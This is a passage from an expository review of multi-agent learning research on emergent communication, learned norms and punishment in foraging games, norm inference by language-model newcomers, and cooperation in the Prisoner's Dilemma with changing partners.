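| 10 | 500,000 | 11,111 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 5 million | 1,010 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 100 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

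Two agents in the largest population met about a hundredth as often as two agents in the smallest (calculated from the other figures), yet they were just as likely to use the same word. The language evidently didn't depend on long practice with particular partners. Success was slightly lower in the larger populations, where a useful word takes longer to reach everyone, but the gap was still narrowing when training ended.

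In populations of 100, the researchers kept the same two agents together for 10, 100 or 500 interactions before drawing a new pair. The longer the pairs stayed together, the lower the success rate, even though the agents still learned after every interaction. Success and conventionality also fell when agents learned from interactions in batches, as is usual in deep learning.

A shared language is easier for a newcomer to learn. On the colour task, the researchers trained populations to 95 per cent success with various imitation weights, then added a new agent that only listened. It needed about 10,000 interactions to understand a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 for one trained with a weight of 1. With more agreement, the newcomer had fewer symbols to learn and heard each one used more consistently.

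### Do larger populations develop better languages?

*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 150 people, divided into groups of different sizes, played a signalling game. The larger groups developed simpler and more consistent languages. Studies like this one led researchers to expect the same of larger populations of neural networks, but this mostly did not happen.

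Graesser and colleagues found in 2019 that once a community had three agents, adding more made little difference. Each agent needed roughly 150,000 to 200,000 plays before average success reached 75 per cent, whatever the size of the community. They thought an effect might appear with far more agents or a harder game.

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, tried both. Their fixed speakers and listeners had to identify one image among 1,024, in populations of up to 100 agents. They also made the comparison stricter. For the cost of training ten pairs as a population, a researcher could train ten separate pairs and keep the best, so a population ought to beat the best pair and not just the average one. These are the success rates on images that the agents hadn't trained on:

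| Training | Faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| Population of 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Population of 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Population size alone gave no consistent benefit. With imitation, a random group of speakers occasionally learned to reproduce the messages of its most successful member. This helped on both sets of images, though not enough to beat the best single pair on ImageNet.

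Rita and colleagues suspected that the simulated populations were too uniform because all the agents learned at the same speed. In their game, the speaker describes an object with four attributes in a message of up to ten symbols, and the listener has to reconstruct the object from the message. They measured several properties of the language, including how similar the speakers' messages were to each other and how compositional the language was, meaning the extent to which similar objects had similar messages. When all the agents learned at the same speed, none of these measures improved in larger populations.

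They then varied how often agents updated their weights in populations of two speakers and two listeners. If listeners learn much faster than speakers, they quickly learn whatever the speakers say, so almost any language works. If speakers learn much faster, the listeners hardly change while the speakers adapt to them. Both speakers then have to find the messages these listeners already understand best, and they tend to find the same ones. Speakers that never listen can therefore come to share a language if their listeners adapt slowly.

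When Rita and colleagues gave every agent its own random learning speed, larger populations did develop better languages. Compositionality was 22 per cent higher on average with 20 speakers than with two, and agreement among speakers rose from low to almost perfect. One explanation they offer is that size helps only because a larger population is more likely to include extreme agents, especially very slow listeners. If one listener in ten were that slow, a population with two listeners would have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one, and a population with 20 would have an 88 per cent chance. The larger populations never did better than the smallest ones with well-chosen speeds.

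Michel and colleagues gave a more general reason for the missing effect. Suppose that a listener hears all N speakers equally often. Let πᵢ(m | x) be the probability that speaker i sends message m for object x, and let π̄ be the average of these over all the speakers. By Bayes's rule, the best the listener can do is to believe that the object is x with probability

ρ(x | m) = π̄(m | x) p(x) / Σ π̄(m | y) p(y),

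where p(x) is how often x is the target and the sum runs over all objects y. Every listener ends up with this same rule. The speakers' combined reward then depends only on π̄, and N has dropped out. A single speaker that switched at random between Ann's words and Ben's would face the same objective as Ann and Ben together. Adding speakers may change how training gets there, but it doesn't change what training rewards.

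Their remedy gives each agent separate speaker and listener networks and trains the listener only on messages from the agent's own speaker. The speaker is still rewarded when other agents' listeners understand it. If Ann's listener knows only Ann's words, Ben's speaker has to use those words to be understood. The total reward has one part for how well each agent understands itself and another for how well agents understand one another.

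To test this, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 agents in a ring, trained each with its two neighbours, and then paired agents that had not trained together.

| | Standard training | Listener tied to its own speaker |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, training partners | 97% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, new partners | 5% | 96% |
| Objects with four attributes, training partners | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Objects with four attributes, new partners | 8% | 40% |

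Standard training produced severe partner overfitting in the ring, which is an extreme case. In the game using objects with attributes, agents with standard training understood new partners 80 per cent of the time when each had trained with four neighbours, and 98 per cent when each had trained with six. Meeting more partners was therefore enough for agents to understand one another in that game, but not to improve the structure of the language. In populations where everyone met everyone, standard training gave about the same compositionality with 3 agents as with 20, but population size again had a clear effect when the listeners were tied.

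Compositionality may have little value in itself. Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between the usual measure of it and success with new natural images. In Toquebiau and colleagues' work, agents send single symbols, so their languages can't be compositional, and the runs with up to 1,000 agents show only that agents in a large population can still agree on a language.

### Speakers of different languages

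The new partners on the ring still belonged to the same population. Pairing agents from separately trained populations is a harder test, because the populations can settle on different conventions, as in the passing game. If each population picks its words at random from 100 symbols, two populations have a 1 in 100 chance of using the same word for a given object.

*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that larger populations became more intelligible to separately trained groups when the agents communicated by sketching. A drawing can resemble what it depicts, which gives separate groups something in common to converge on. This resemblance is probably why population size could help, so the result gives little reason to expect the same effect with arbitrary symbols.

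Separate languages can merge if their speakers meet. Graesser and colleagues trained two communities of ten agents separately, then connected about a fifth of the possible pairs between them and continued training. Agents that never met anyone from the other community also learned to communicate with it, because the new usage spread through the agents that had. After 200,000 plays, these agents succeeded together 66 per cent of the time when training between communities was twice as frequent as training within them, and 52 per cent when it was half as frequent.

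When one community was clearly larger, its language replaced the other's. Two communities of nearly equal size developed a new language that was simpler than both originals and partly intelligible to speakers of either. When five communities formed a chain, each in contact only with its neighbours, agents understood adjacent communities almost as well as their own, but agents from opposite ends of the chain did little better than chance.

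## Norms and punishment in simulated foraging societies

An agent that uses a word its partner doesn't know needs no punishment, because the failed message already loses it reward. Punishment matters more when breaking a rule would otherwise increase an agent's reward, or when the agent can't tell that its behaviour is harmful. Researchers have built both situations into foraging games, where learning agents eat berries for reward and can fire a beam at one another. The games differ in who decides what counts as an offence and in which agents play together.

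### A poisonous berry and a harmless taboo

Köster and colleagues introduced the berry-taboo game in their 2020 paper on silly rules. The PNAS version is *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022). *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), a manuscript, describes the methods in full. In all three versions, the program draws eight of the 12 learners for each episode.

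An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Berries come in 24 colours and grow back fast enough that players don't compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points, but pink ones are poisonous. A hundred steps after a player eats a pink berry, every further berry it eats is worth only 1 point. Players can't see when the poison is affecting them or anyone else.

If a colour is taboo, the game marks any player that eats it by changing that player's appearance. The other players can see the mark, but the offender can't, and it disappears after a successful punishment. The beam has these payoffs:

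| Target | Punisher gets | Target gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked player | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked player | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Every punishment lowers the group's total reward, but hitting a marked player earns the punisher nearly as much as four berries. Agents therefore have a reason from the start to enforce the taboo and only have to learn how.

The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first had no taboo, the second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the third added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a silly rule. They trained five populations in the first version and 15 in each of the others.

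A rough calculation shows why a taboo might help. Suppose that pink is taboo, that q is the probability of punishment after eating a pink berry, and that the player will eat k more berries after the poison takes effect. Ignoring discounting, the pink berry is worth

4 − 35q − 3k.

If k is 50, an agent loses 150 points to the poison, more than it would lose from four punishments. Yet agents in the version without a taboo never learned to avoid pink berries. By the time the poison took effect, they had eaten many other berries and met other players, so the learning algorithm couldn't connect the loss with its cause. Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. Punishment makes the problem easier because the loss can come much sooner after the offence.

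For the harmless taboo berry, the poison term drops out, leaving 4 − 35q. Eating the berry is therefore better than eating nothing while q is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent. This means a taboo does little to deter players from eating a berry until the other players can punish fairly reliably.

### Enforcement comes before compliance

Agents acted at random at first, hitting unmarked players as well as marked ones. They soon stopped hitting unmarked players, because each such hit lost them 20 points. Then they became better at hitting marked players, and successful punishments increased. Punishments fell again as agents learned to avoid the taboo berries. The researchers had to count the berries to establish this order, because the time players spend marked falls both when they commit fewer offences and when punishers catch offenders faster.

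The taboo on the harmless berry seems to help by giving agents more practice at punishing. All offenders carry the same mark, so an agent that learns to chase and hit those who ate the harmless berry can also punish those who ate the poisonous one. Compliance doesn't transfer in the same way, because an agent has to learn which colours to avoid. Early in training, groups with two taboos ate more taboo berries than groups with one because there were twice as many available, but later they ate fewer in total.

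Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the group's total reward, including the reward lost through punishment. Adding the harmless taboo significantly raised the total in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two gains remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. The final periods showed no significant gain, so the taboo helped groups learn sooner but didn't leave them better off in the end. It reduced poisoning for longer than it raised reward. Köster and colleagues suggest that the reward lost in maintaining a useless rule may have offset this benefit, or that agents may have avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as by moving more slowly.

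Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training also spent less time poisoned in the next fifth. With one taboo the correlation was strong (r = −0.79), but with two it was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). A correlation across runs can't show that the early punishment caused the later avoidance, because each agent's behavior affects what the others learn.

The researchers therefore tested agents one at a time. They saved each network at 20 points in training, placed the agent in an empty room with one berry or one marked player, and timed how long it took to eat the berry or zap the player, up to 30 steps. Agents didn't learn during these tests. Those that had trained with two taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked player faster than those that had trained with one. Early punishing again went with later avoidance (r = −0.86 with one taboo,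 −0.46 with two), although the second correlation narrowly missed significance. These tests confirm what the agents had learned, but not whether early punishing caused the later avoidance, because the agents had still trained together.

The tests also suggest that punishing didn't depend on familiar partners. Agents zapped a marked figure in an empty room, though they hadn't dealt with it earlier in the episode. This is to be expected, because a marked target is worth 15 points whoever it is. The game also marks the same colours in every run, so populations trained separately should agree on what to punish, unlike corridor populations that have settled on different sides. Drawing eight players from 12 may have affected how quickly agents learned this norm, but it can't have determined what the norm was.

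### Planting one colour

The orchard game that Köster, McKee and colleagues used to study conventions is also known as Allelopathic Harvest. The map has 685 berry plants, initially split evenly between five colours. The more plants there are of one colour, the faster berries of that colour ripen, and this effect accelerates as the colour spreads. Everyone would eat more if the whole orchard were one colour. But replanting benefits everyone while taking time that a player could spend eating, and players disagree about which colour to plant.

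All 24 agents play in every episode, and each keeps the same favourite colour throughout training. Köster and colleagues separated two obstacles by changing the tastes and the starting colours:

| Plants at the start | Tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Highest berry consumption |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Equally high, with no replanting or zapping |
| Five colours | All prefer yellow | Lower |
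| Five colours | Four equal groups | Lowest, with more zapping |

The difference between the last two rows reflects the start-up problem. While support is split, an agent that plants its favourite colour may waste its time because others will plant over it. The agents that all prefer yellow don't have this problem, but they still fall short of a yellow orchard because they free-ride. Once about 58 per cent of the plants are one colour, an agent does better by eating and leaving the planting to others. If 24 players share the extra berries equally, 23/24 of what a planter produces goes to the other players.

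The second row also shows how stable a convention can be once established. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they did not strongly pursue it in an orchard that started yellow.

Longer runs had groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, and the largest group preferred red. At first each group planted its preferred colour. The agents that preferred blue then began to plant red, and later those that preferred yellow did too. Red became the main colour although fewer than half of the agents preferred it. The agents that switched got 1 point for each red berry instead of 2 for their favourite, but berries of a common colour ripen faster. Replanting also declined over time, which suggests that agents were undoing less of one another's work.

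In another experiment, eight agents with a very strong preference for one colour shifted the orchard towards it, although 16 agents mildly preferred another. When the four groups were the same size, the agents planted whichever colour the researchers had made brightest on the screen. So an arbitrary feature of the display can settle a convention when tastes are evenly divided.

Punishment didn't support these conventions. Players could zap others out of the game for 200 steps, but zapping wasn't tied to any rule, and it also removed a competitor. Agents settled on a colour more thoroughly without the zapping beam. They zapped one another more when added walls confined them to quarters of the map.

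The closest test of partner sampling in these studies is the variant that fills the 24 places from 12 networks. Agents that prefer a given colour are much more common in some episodes than in others, so they could have learned to plant whatever suited the current mix, but didn't. An agent has to work out the mix from what it can see, and its network may not have been able to do that. The variant also changed the number of networks and the mix of tastes, so it can't isolate the effect of meeting different partners.

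### Learning what to punish

Unlike the berry-taboo game, the orchard has no built-in norm. Vinitsky and colleagues, who wanted agents to develop their own norms, used a smaller orchard with 16 agents, all present in every episode. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Blue berries are also available, but no agent prefers them. Agents take the colour of the last berry they planted and may turn grey when they eat, so free-riders are usually grey. The first time an agent is hit by another's beam, it freezes for 25 steps and carries a mark. If it is hit again while the mark lasts, it loses 10 points and is removed from play for another 25 steps.

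Each agent has a classifier, a separate network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish the player in it. It learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, including those on which it didn't. If Ψ is the classifier's estimate, an agent that zaps somebody receives an extra reward of

+α if Ψ ≥ 0.5, and −β if Ψ < 0.5.

In the orchard, agents received a reward of α = 0.2 for punishing what the group usually punished and a penalty of β = 0.4 for punishing anything else. The policy also received the classifier's output.

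This reward can turn a small accident into a norm, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Their training method helps explain it. Because zaps are rare, they gave zaps and non-zaps equal total weight when training the classifier. An accurate classifier's estimate therefore exceeds 0.5 whenever agents zap a kind of player more often than average, even if they seldom do so. Suppose half of all targets are green and half are red, and untrained agents happen to zap green ones 3 per cent of the time and red ones 2 per cent. The classifier's estimate would be about 0.55 for green and 0.44 for red. From then on, agents would be rewarded for zapping green players and penalized for zapping red ones, so the difference would grow.

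Over 20 runs in the orchard, these agents raised the most common colour's share of the plants above 50 per cent on average. They also earned more than agents without the classifier, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. The total amount of zapping hardly changed, so the benefit must have come from a change in whom they zapped. Free-riders and agents that planted the second colour were more likely to be zapped than agents that planted the dominant colour.

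The dominant colour was sometimes blue. If agents plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifier learns to label blue as approved, and the group can settle on it. In a red orchard, half the agents get 2 points per berry and half get 1, for an average of 1.5. In a blue one, every agent gets 1. Moving from blue to red would therefore help half of the agents and leave the others no worse off once the plants had changed. But an agent that starts the change alone risks punishment, so enforcement can keep a group in a worse convention as well as a better one.

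To test how much the public record mattered, the researchers used another game, Clean Up, in which players eat apples that grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the public record. Each agent sees only some of the punishments, so its private record is smaller and may give a distorted picture of the norm.

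The researchers also had to stop training the classifier early, because when it kept learning, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that agents stop committing an offence once punishment makes it unrewarding, which leaves the classifier with no recent examples. It may then stop classifying the behaviour as an offence, and the behaviour can return.

A public record may also matter when each episode samples only some of the population, because every agent learns from the same punishments, whoever it has met. If records were private, agents that met different partners could form different ideas of the norm. This is an inference that the orchard experiment could not test, because all 16 agents met in every episode.

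### Displaying the rule on an altar

Human groups often have a recognised authority, such as a chief or a court, that announces the rules. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) adds an altar with this role to an orchard with 16 learners and three colours. The altar is a patch of nine squares in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour, which was red in these experiments. An agent that steps on the altar stores that colour in a memory slot. Eight agents preferred red and eight preferred green.

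The paper compares three versions:

| Version | Punisher's payoff for hitting a red player | For hitting any other player | Rule on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hidden rule | −10 | +10 | No |
| Altar | −10 | +10 | Yes |

A punished agent loses 10 points in every version. With free sanctioning, the agents never agreed on a colour. With either the hidden rule or the altar, trained agents had turned more than 95 per cent of the orchard red by halfway through an episode. Groups with the altar earned the most from berries, net of penalties received, and reached a mostly red orchard earlier in training. They also kept punishing free-riders, whereas agents with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing, and some went back to free-riding or planted other colours.

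It isn't clear why the altar helped. It showed red in every episode, and the payoffs for punishment already favoured red, so an agent could learn the rule without visiting it. *Altared Environments* suggests that the display makes it easier to connect the rule with the payoffs. Changing the altar's colour between episodes would better test whether agents can read it, since a habit of punishing everyone who isn't red would then fail. The paper leaves changing rules to future work.

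### Comparing the schedules

| Study | Learners | Places per episode | Who plays | Lasting tastes | What defines an offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry taboo | 12 | 8 | Random draw without replacement | None | The game, through a mark |
| Orchard | 24 | 24 | Everyone | Yes | Nothing |
| Orchard, sampled variant | 12 | 24 | Random draw with replacement | Yes, tied to the network | Nothing |
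| Learned classifier | 16 | 16 | Everyone | Yes | Past punishments by the group |
| Altar | 16 | 16 | Everyone | Yes | The game, through payoffs and a display |

None of these studies changes only how the program draws partners, and none shuffles tastes between episodes. Comparing them can't show what the schedule contributed, because they also differ in their rewards, maps, growth rules and learning algorithms. For instance, the berry-taboo agents met changing partners and learned to enforce a rule, while the orchard agents always met the same partners and free-rode, but the berry-taboo game rewards agents for punishing offenders and the original orchard doesn't. The altar agents also met the same partners every time, and they overcame most of the free-riding once the game rewarded them for punishing it.

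A direct test would train the same agents in the same game under two schedules, such as a fixed group of eight berry eaters and a group of eight drawn from 12, with equal experience per agent. Cross-play would then show whether either kind of group had developed habits that agents from outside it don't share.

### What rotating tastes might change

In the orchard, taste is a type, so an agent keeps the same taste when its partners change. The program could instead reassign tastes in each episode, as it might reassign roles. The following discussion of that case is inferred from the payoffs.

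Take the groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 in a fully red orchard. With lasting tastes, 11 agents get 2 points per berry in every episode and the other 13 get 1. With rotating tastes, every agent prefers red in 11 episodes out of 24 and averages

(11 × 2 + 13 × 1) / 24 ≈ 1.46

points per berry. The convention would no longer have permanent winners and losers.

Whether this would make agreement easier depends on what the agents can observe. If each agent knew its taste at the start of an episode, those that preferred green would still gain from a green orchard, so the disagreement would remain. If agents didn't know their taste and couldn't work it out from the first few berries, they would all learn the same average values, about 1.46 for red, 1.21 for the next most popular colour and 1.17 for each of the other two preferred colours. They would then all favour red, which should reduce the start-up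 problem.

One result supports the second case. When Köster and colleagues made every colour equally valuable to every agent, the agents concentrated their planting on fewer colours and earned more. Rotating hidden tastes among four equal groups would make the colours similarly valuable to each agent on average, except that the fifth would be worth slightly less.

Rotating tastes would probably not solve the free-rider problem, which appeared even when all 24 agents had the same taste. It probably would not stop a group with learned classifiers from settling on blue either, since blue would still be no agent's favourite in any episode. But it would change how a convention spreads. In the long runs, one group of agents gave up its colour before another did. With rotating tastes, there would be no lasting groups to switch colours, and each network would have to learn to act on every taste,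 from fewer episodes of each.

### Newcomers who have to infer the norm

All the agents so far helped to form the pattern they followed, or learned a rule alongside everyone else. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a newcomer can work out a norm that already exists, mostly using large language models. One newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, with five to nine scripted residents. It has to complete its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and discover a hidden norm, for example that people must queue in a zigzag or may leave only by a certain door.

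The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from its training. The environment lets agents break a norm but immediately marks the offender with a red cross that everyone can see. Because this marking is automatic, the test covers recognising and following a norm but not enforcing one. At least one resident breaks the norm in each learning episode, so the newcomer has a violation to learn from.

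The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and it writes down what it believes the norm is. The researchers then hold this belief fixed and start new episodes, some in the same layout and some in a different one. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the task without violating the norm. A planner that takes the shortest route and ignores the norm always fails.

| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
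|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best reinforcement learner (DQN) | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed about 96 per cent of its goals, so the tasks were not the main obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working the norm out. The human figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, with about four people attempting each one, so it overstates how well a typical person did. The reinforcement learners trained from scratch on a single norm for a million steps, and the little they learned hardly carried over to a new layout.

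The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw somebody else break it, and hardly at all after they watched residents comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other social groups. It held this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without receiving a cross, and gave it up only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, either exclusively or along with learning from their own violations.

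Li and colleagues also tested whether the models were only copying the residents. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, they gave all the residents an additional, unrelated habit. The model never treated the habit as the norm, and it still succeeded every time with six of the eight norms.

Fine-tuning a small model on 33 of the norms helped only a little. The model was tested on the other 17, some of which closely resembled norms it had seen. The best version had practised both choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions. It succeeded in seven of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent), compared with none before training, but still learned almost nothing from watching the residents.

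## Cooperation when partners change

Random re-pairing helps a population in the corridor settle on one side, but it can make cooperation harder in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gains by defecting, but it may cooperate if it could meet the same partner again and face retaliation. This is known as direct reciprocity. If partners change after every meeting, a defector may never meet its victim again, so the re-pairing that reduces partner overfitting can also remove a reason to cooperate.

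### What the threat of retaliation is worth

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If an agent's partner, B, cooperates until the agent defects against it and then always defects against that agent, defecting gains the agent 1 point immediately, but it gets 1 point instead of 3 at every later meeting with B. The agent therefore scores more by defecting if the expected number of later meetings with B is less than 0.5.

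If the game continues after each round with probability δ, and m is the chance that the agent's partner in any later round is B, the expected number of later meetings is

M = m · δ / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, nine more rounds follow on average.

| Pairing | Expected later meetings with B | Expected cost of B's retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | 9 | 18 |
| Random, 4 agents | 3 | 6 |
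| Random, 12 agents | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Random, 20 agents | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Random, 100 agents | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The gain from defecting is always 1, so B's retaliation deters the agent in a population of 12 but not in one of 20. B must also be able to recognise the agent, because otherwise most of its retaliation falls on agents that did not defect.

People cooperate more when they are likely to meet again. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* reports that players cooperated 9 per cent of the time in one-shot games and 38 per cent of the time when the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing.

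For a learning agent, the later meetings usually have to fall within the same episode. The agent's return includes only the rewards from that episode, so if B retaliates in a later episode, the training signal doesn't connect the loss with the original defection.

### When the whole community retaliates

Other players can retaliate in the victim's place. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members change partners and know only their own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes the contagion strategy that sustains this cooperation. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection in one of its own games, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the population until it comes back to the player who started it.

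Suppose there are four agents with the payoffs above and δ = 0.9. If A defects against B in the first round and keeps defecting, it has a 1/3 chance of meeting B again in the second round, in which case both get 1. Otherwise, A and B each exploit one of the remaining agents, and after that everyone defects. A's expected total is 15.6, compared with 30 if it had always cooperated.

But B also has to be willing to spread the defection. By cooperating for one more round, B could slow the collapse and keep some profitable partners for longer. In this example, B expects 12.9 points if it defects immediately and 12.5 if it waits a round, so the threat is credible by a narrow margin.

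Kandori's result therefore depends on two conditions. First, players must be patient enough to care about the eventual collapse of cooperation. Second, the loss from cooperating with a defector must be large enough, relative to the gain from defecting and the size of the population, that a player who has met a defector would rather defect too. Pei points out that as the population grows, the required loss becomes implausibly large. A single defection also eventually destroys cooperation throughout the population.

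*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that milder punishment solves much of this problem. In one version, all players see the same random number after each round, and when it is high enough they disregard past defections and cooperate again. Players are more willing to punish when cooperation can resume, because they lose less by spreading defection. Cooperation is then possible with any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs if players are patient enough, and it survives small amounts of noise. Ellison also found a way to do without the shared random number.

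Noise matters for learning agents because they explore. If each of 20 agents picks an action at random 5 per cent of the time, at least one will defect by accident in about 40 per cent of rounds. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, note that classic models such as Kandori's leave out noise. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that even a small fraction of players who never change their behaviour destabilises the mechanisms proposed in earlier work, although cooperation can survive if players see a few of their partner's past actions.

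### A test with people

Kandori's theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether they do, using groups of 14 people. Each game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and they checked that contagion could sustain cooperation with their payoffs in groups of up to 30. In some sessions, players kept the same partner throughout a game and got a new one for the next, while in others they got a random partner every round.

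| Cooperation rate | Same partner within a game | New random partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first game | 48% | 43% |
| First half of the session | 46% | 10.5% |
| Second half of the session | 63% | 4.5% |

The two groups started out much alike, with no significant difference in the first round, and then moved in opposite directions. Groups of six did no better with random partners. Telling players what their new partner had done in the previous round made no significant difference. Telling them the average payoff in their partner's previous game helped a little, but cooperation stayed below 20 per cent.

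Duffy and Ochs also switched some groups between fixed partners and partners who changed every round, halfway through. People who had learned to cooperate with a fixed partner largely stopped after the switch, and people who had been defecting began to cooperate once they could keep a partner.

In the sessions with lasting partners, players met someone new in each game, yet they became more likely to cooperate with a stranger in the first round. Changing partners between games therefore didn't prevent cooperation from becoming the usual way to play.

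### Letting agents choose their partners

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) compares random pairing with partner choice among Q-learning agents. The game has the same payoffs as the example above. In each round, every agent sees what the others did last and chooses a partner, who can't refuse. The two then play the game once, and each can respond to the other's last action.

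With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. With partner choice, training went through four phases:

1. The agents hadn't yet learned whom to choose, so cooperation brought no future benefit and nearly all of them defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they were choosing partners that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. Cooperators played more often as a result, which made up for some of their losses.
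3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Exploitation became less rewarding and mutual cooperation spread.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents were playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last action, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

When agents can choose their partners, the threat of not being chosen discourages defection, in place of the threat of meeting the victim again. This works partly because no payoff in the game is negative, so an extra game can never lower an agent's total. If exploited cooperators lost points instead of getting 0, being chosen often could lower their totals in the second phase, and cooperation might not get started.

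Tit-for-tat also has a drawback in this setting, because an agent that defects to punish a defector looks like a defector in the next round, so others avoid it. Agents that always cooperated didn't have this problem, and they earned the most in the third phase, although they depended on others to punish defectors. With more exploration, agents moved through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end, and with too little they never reached stable cooperation, even with twice as many episodes.

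### Punishment and public reputations

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) combines partner choice with punishment and public reputation scores. In populations of five, each agent either chose a partner by reputation or got a random one, then played ten rounds with it. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in someone else's game (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment. An agent's reputation rose when it cooperated or punished a defector, and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator.

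The researchers tried two payoffs for punishing a defector. When the punisher lost 3 points overall, no population learned to cooperate, even with partner choice. A better reputation evidently wasn't enough to make up for the lost points. When the punisher gained 2 points, every population learned to cooperate, including those with random partners. As in the berry-taboo game, the environment's rules determined which punishments earned a reward.

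Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated most and learned fastest, but they earned the least reward. Their agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, which reduced the reward of both the punisher and the punished, and they had twice as many opportunities to punish. Populations with direct punishment and partner choice cooperated slightly less but earned the most reward, because their agents rarely needed to punish once they had learned whom to punish.

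In separate tests without punishment, reputation scores and experience of past games were not enough to produce cooperation.

### Learning what counts as a good reputation

The reputation scores in those experiments followed fixed rules. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn the rules as well. Their agents play a donation game, in which a donor can give up some reward (0.3 in most experiments) to give a recipient more (0.5). Ten agents play in random pairs for 50 steps. Each keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at zero in each episode.

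The COOPER method has three parts that learn together. One updates an agent's scores after it receives its neighbours' opinions, another updates them after its own games, and the third is a policy that uses the scores to decide whether to donate. The social network determines which agents share opinions with each other, but agents are paired at random for games.

COOPER agents cooperated in every network that Song and colleagues tried, whereas agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, ended up defecting. Cooperation never emerged when COOPER lacked the part that learns from an agent's own games, and it fell sharply without gossip. But the agents' agreement about reputations is partly built in, because training also pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores.

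The agents learned different strategies in different networks. In a fully connected network, where each agent receives every other agent's opinions, all ten learned the same strategy, tending to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and to cooperate with partners they had defected against. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many neighbours and most agents have few, the hubs behaved similarly. The less-connected agents cooperated only some of the time if their last meeting with the partner had ended in mutual cooperation, and always cooperated otherwise.

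Cooperation was highest in scale-free networks and lowest in fully connected ones. Song and colleagues suggest that hubs receive information from so many agents that they are in a similar position to agents in a fully connected network, while other agents have to rely on a few neighbours and their own experience.

They call these patterns reputation norms, but the patterns don't look much like approval of cooperation backed by sanctions. Two agents that follow the fully connected pattern would alternate between cooperating and defecting, which looks more like taking turns. The well-known reputation rules in evolutionary theory generally do the opposite, rewarding a partner that has just cooperated and refusing one that has just defected. The patterns also depend on past meetings with the same partner, so even with random pairing these agents could use direct experience as well as gossip.

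### Cooperation with a new partner every episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents learned to cooperate without partner choice, punishment or reputation scores, because their partners varied. This seems to contradict the idea that changing partners undermines reciprocity.

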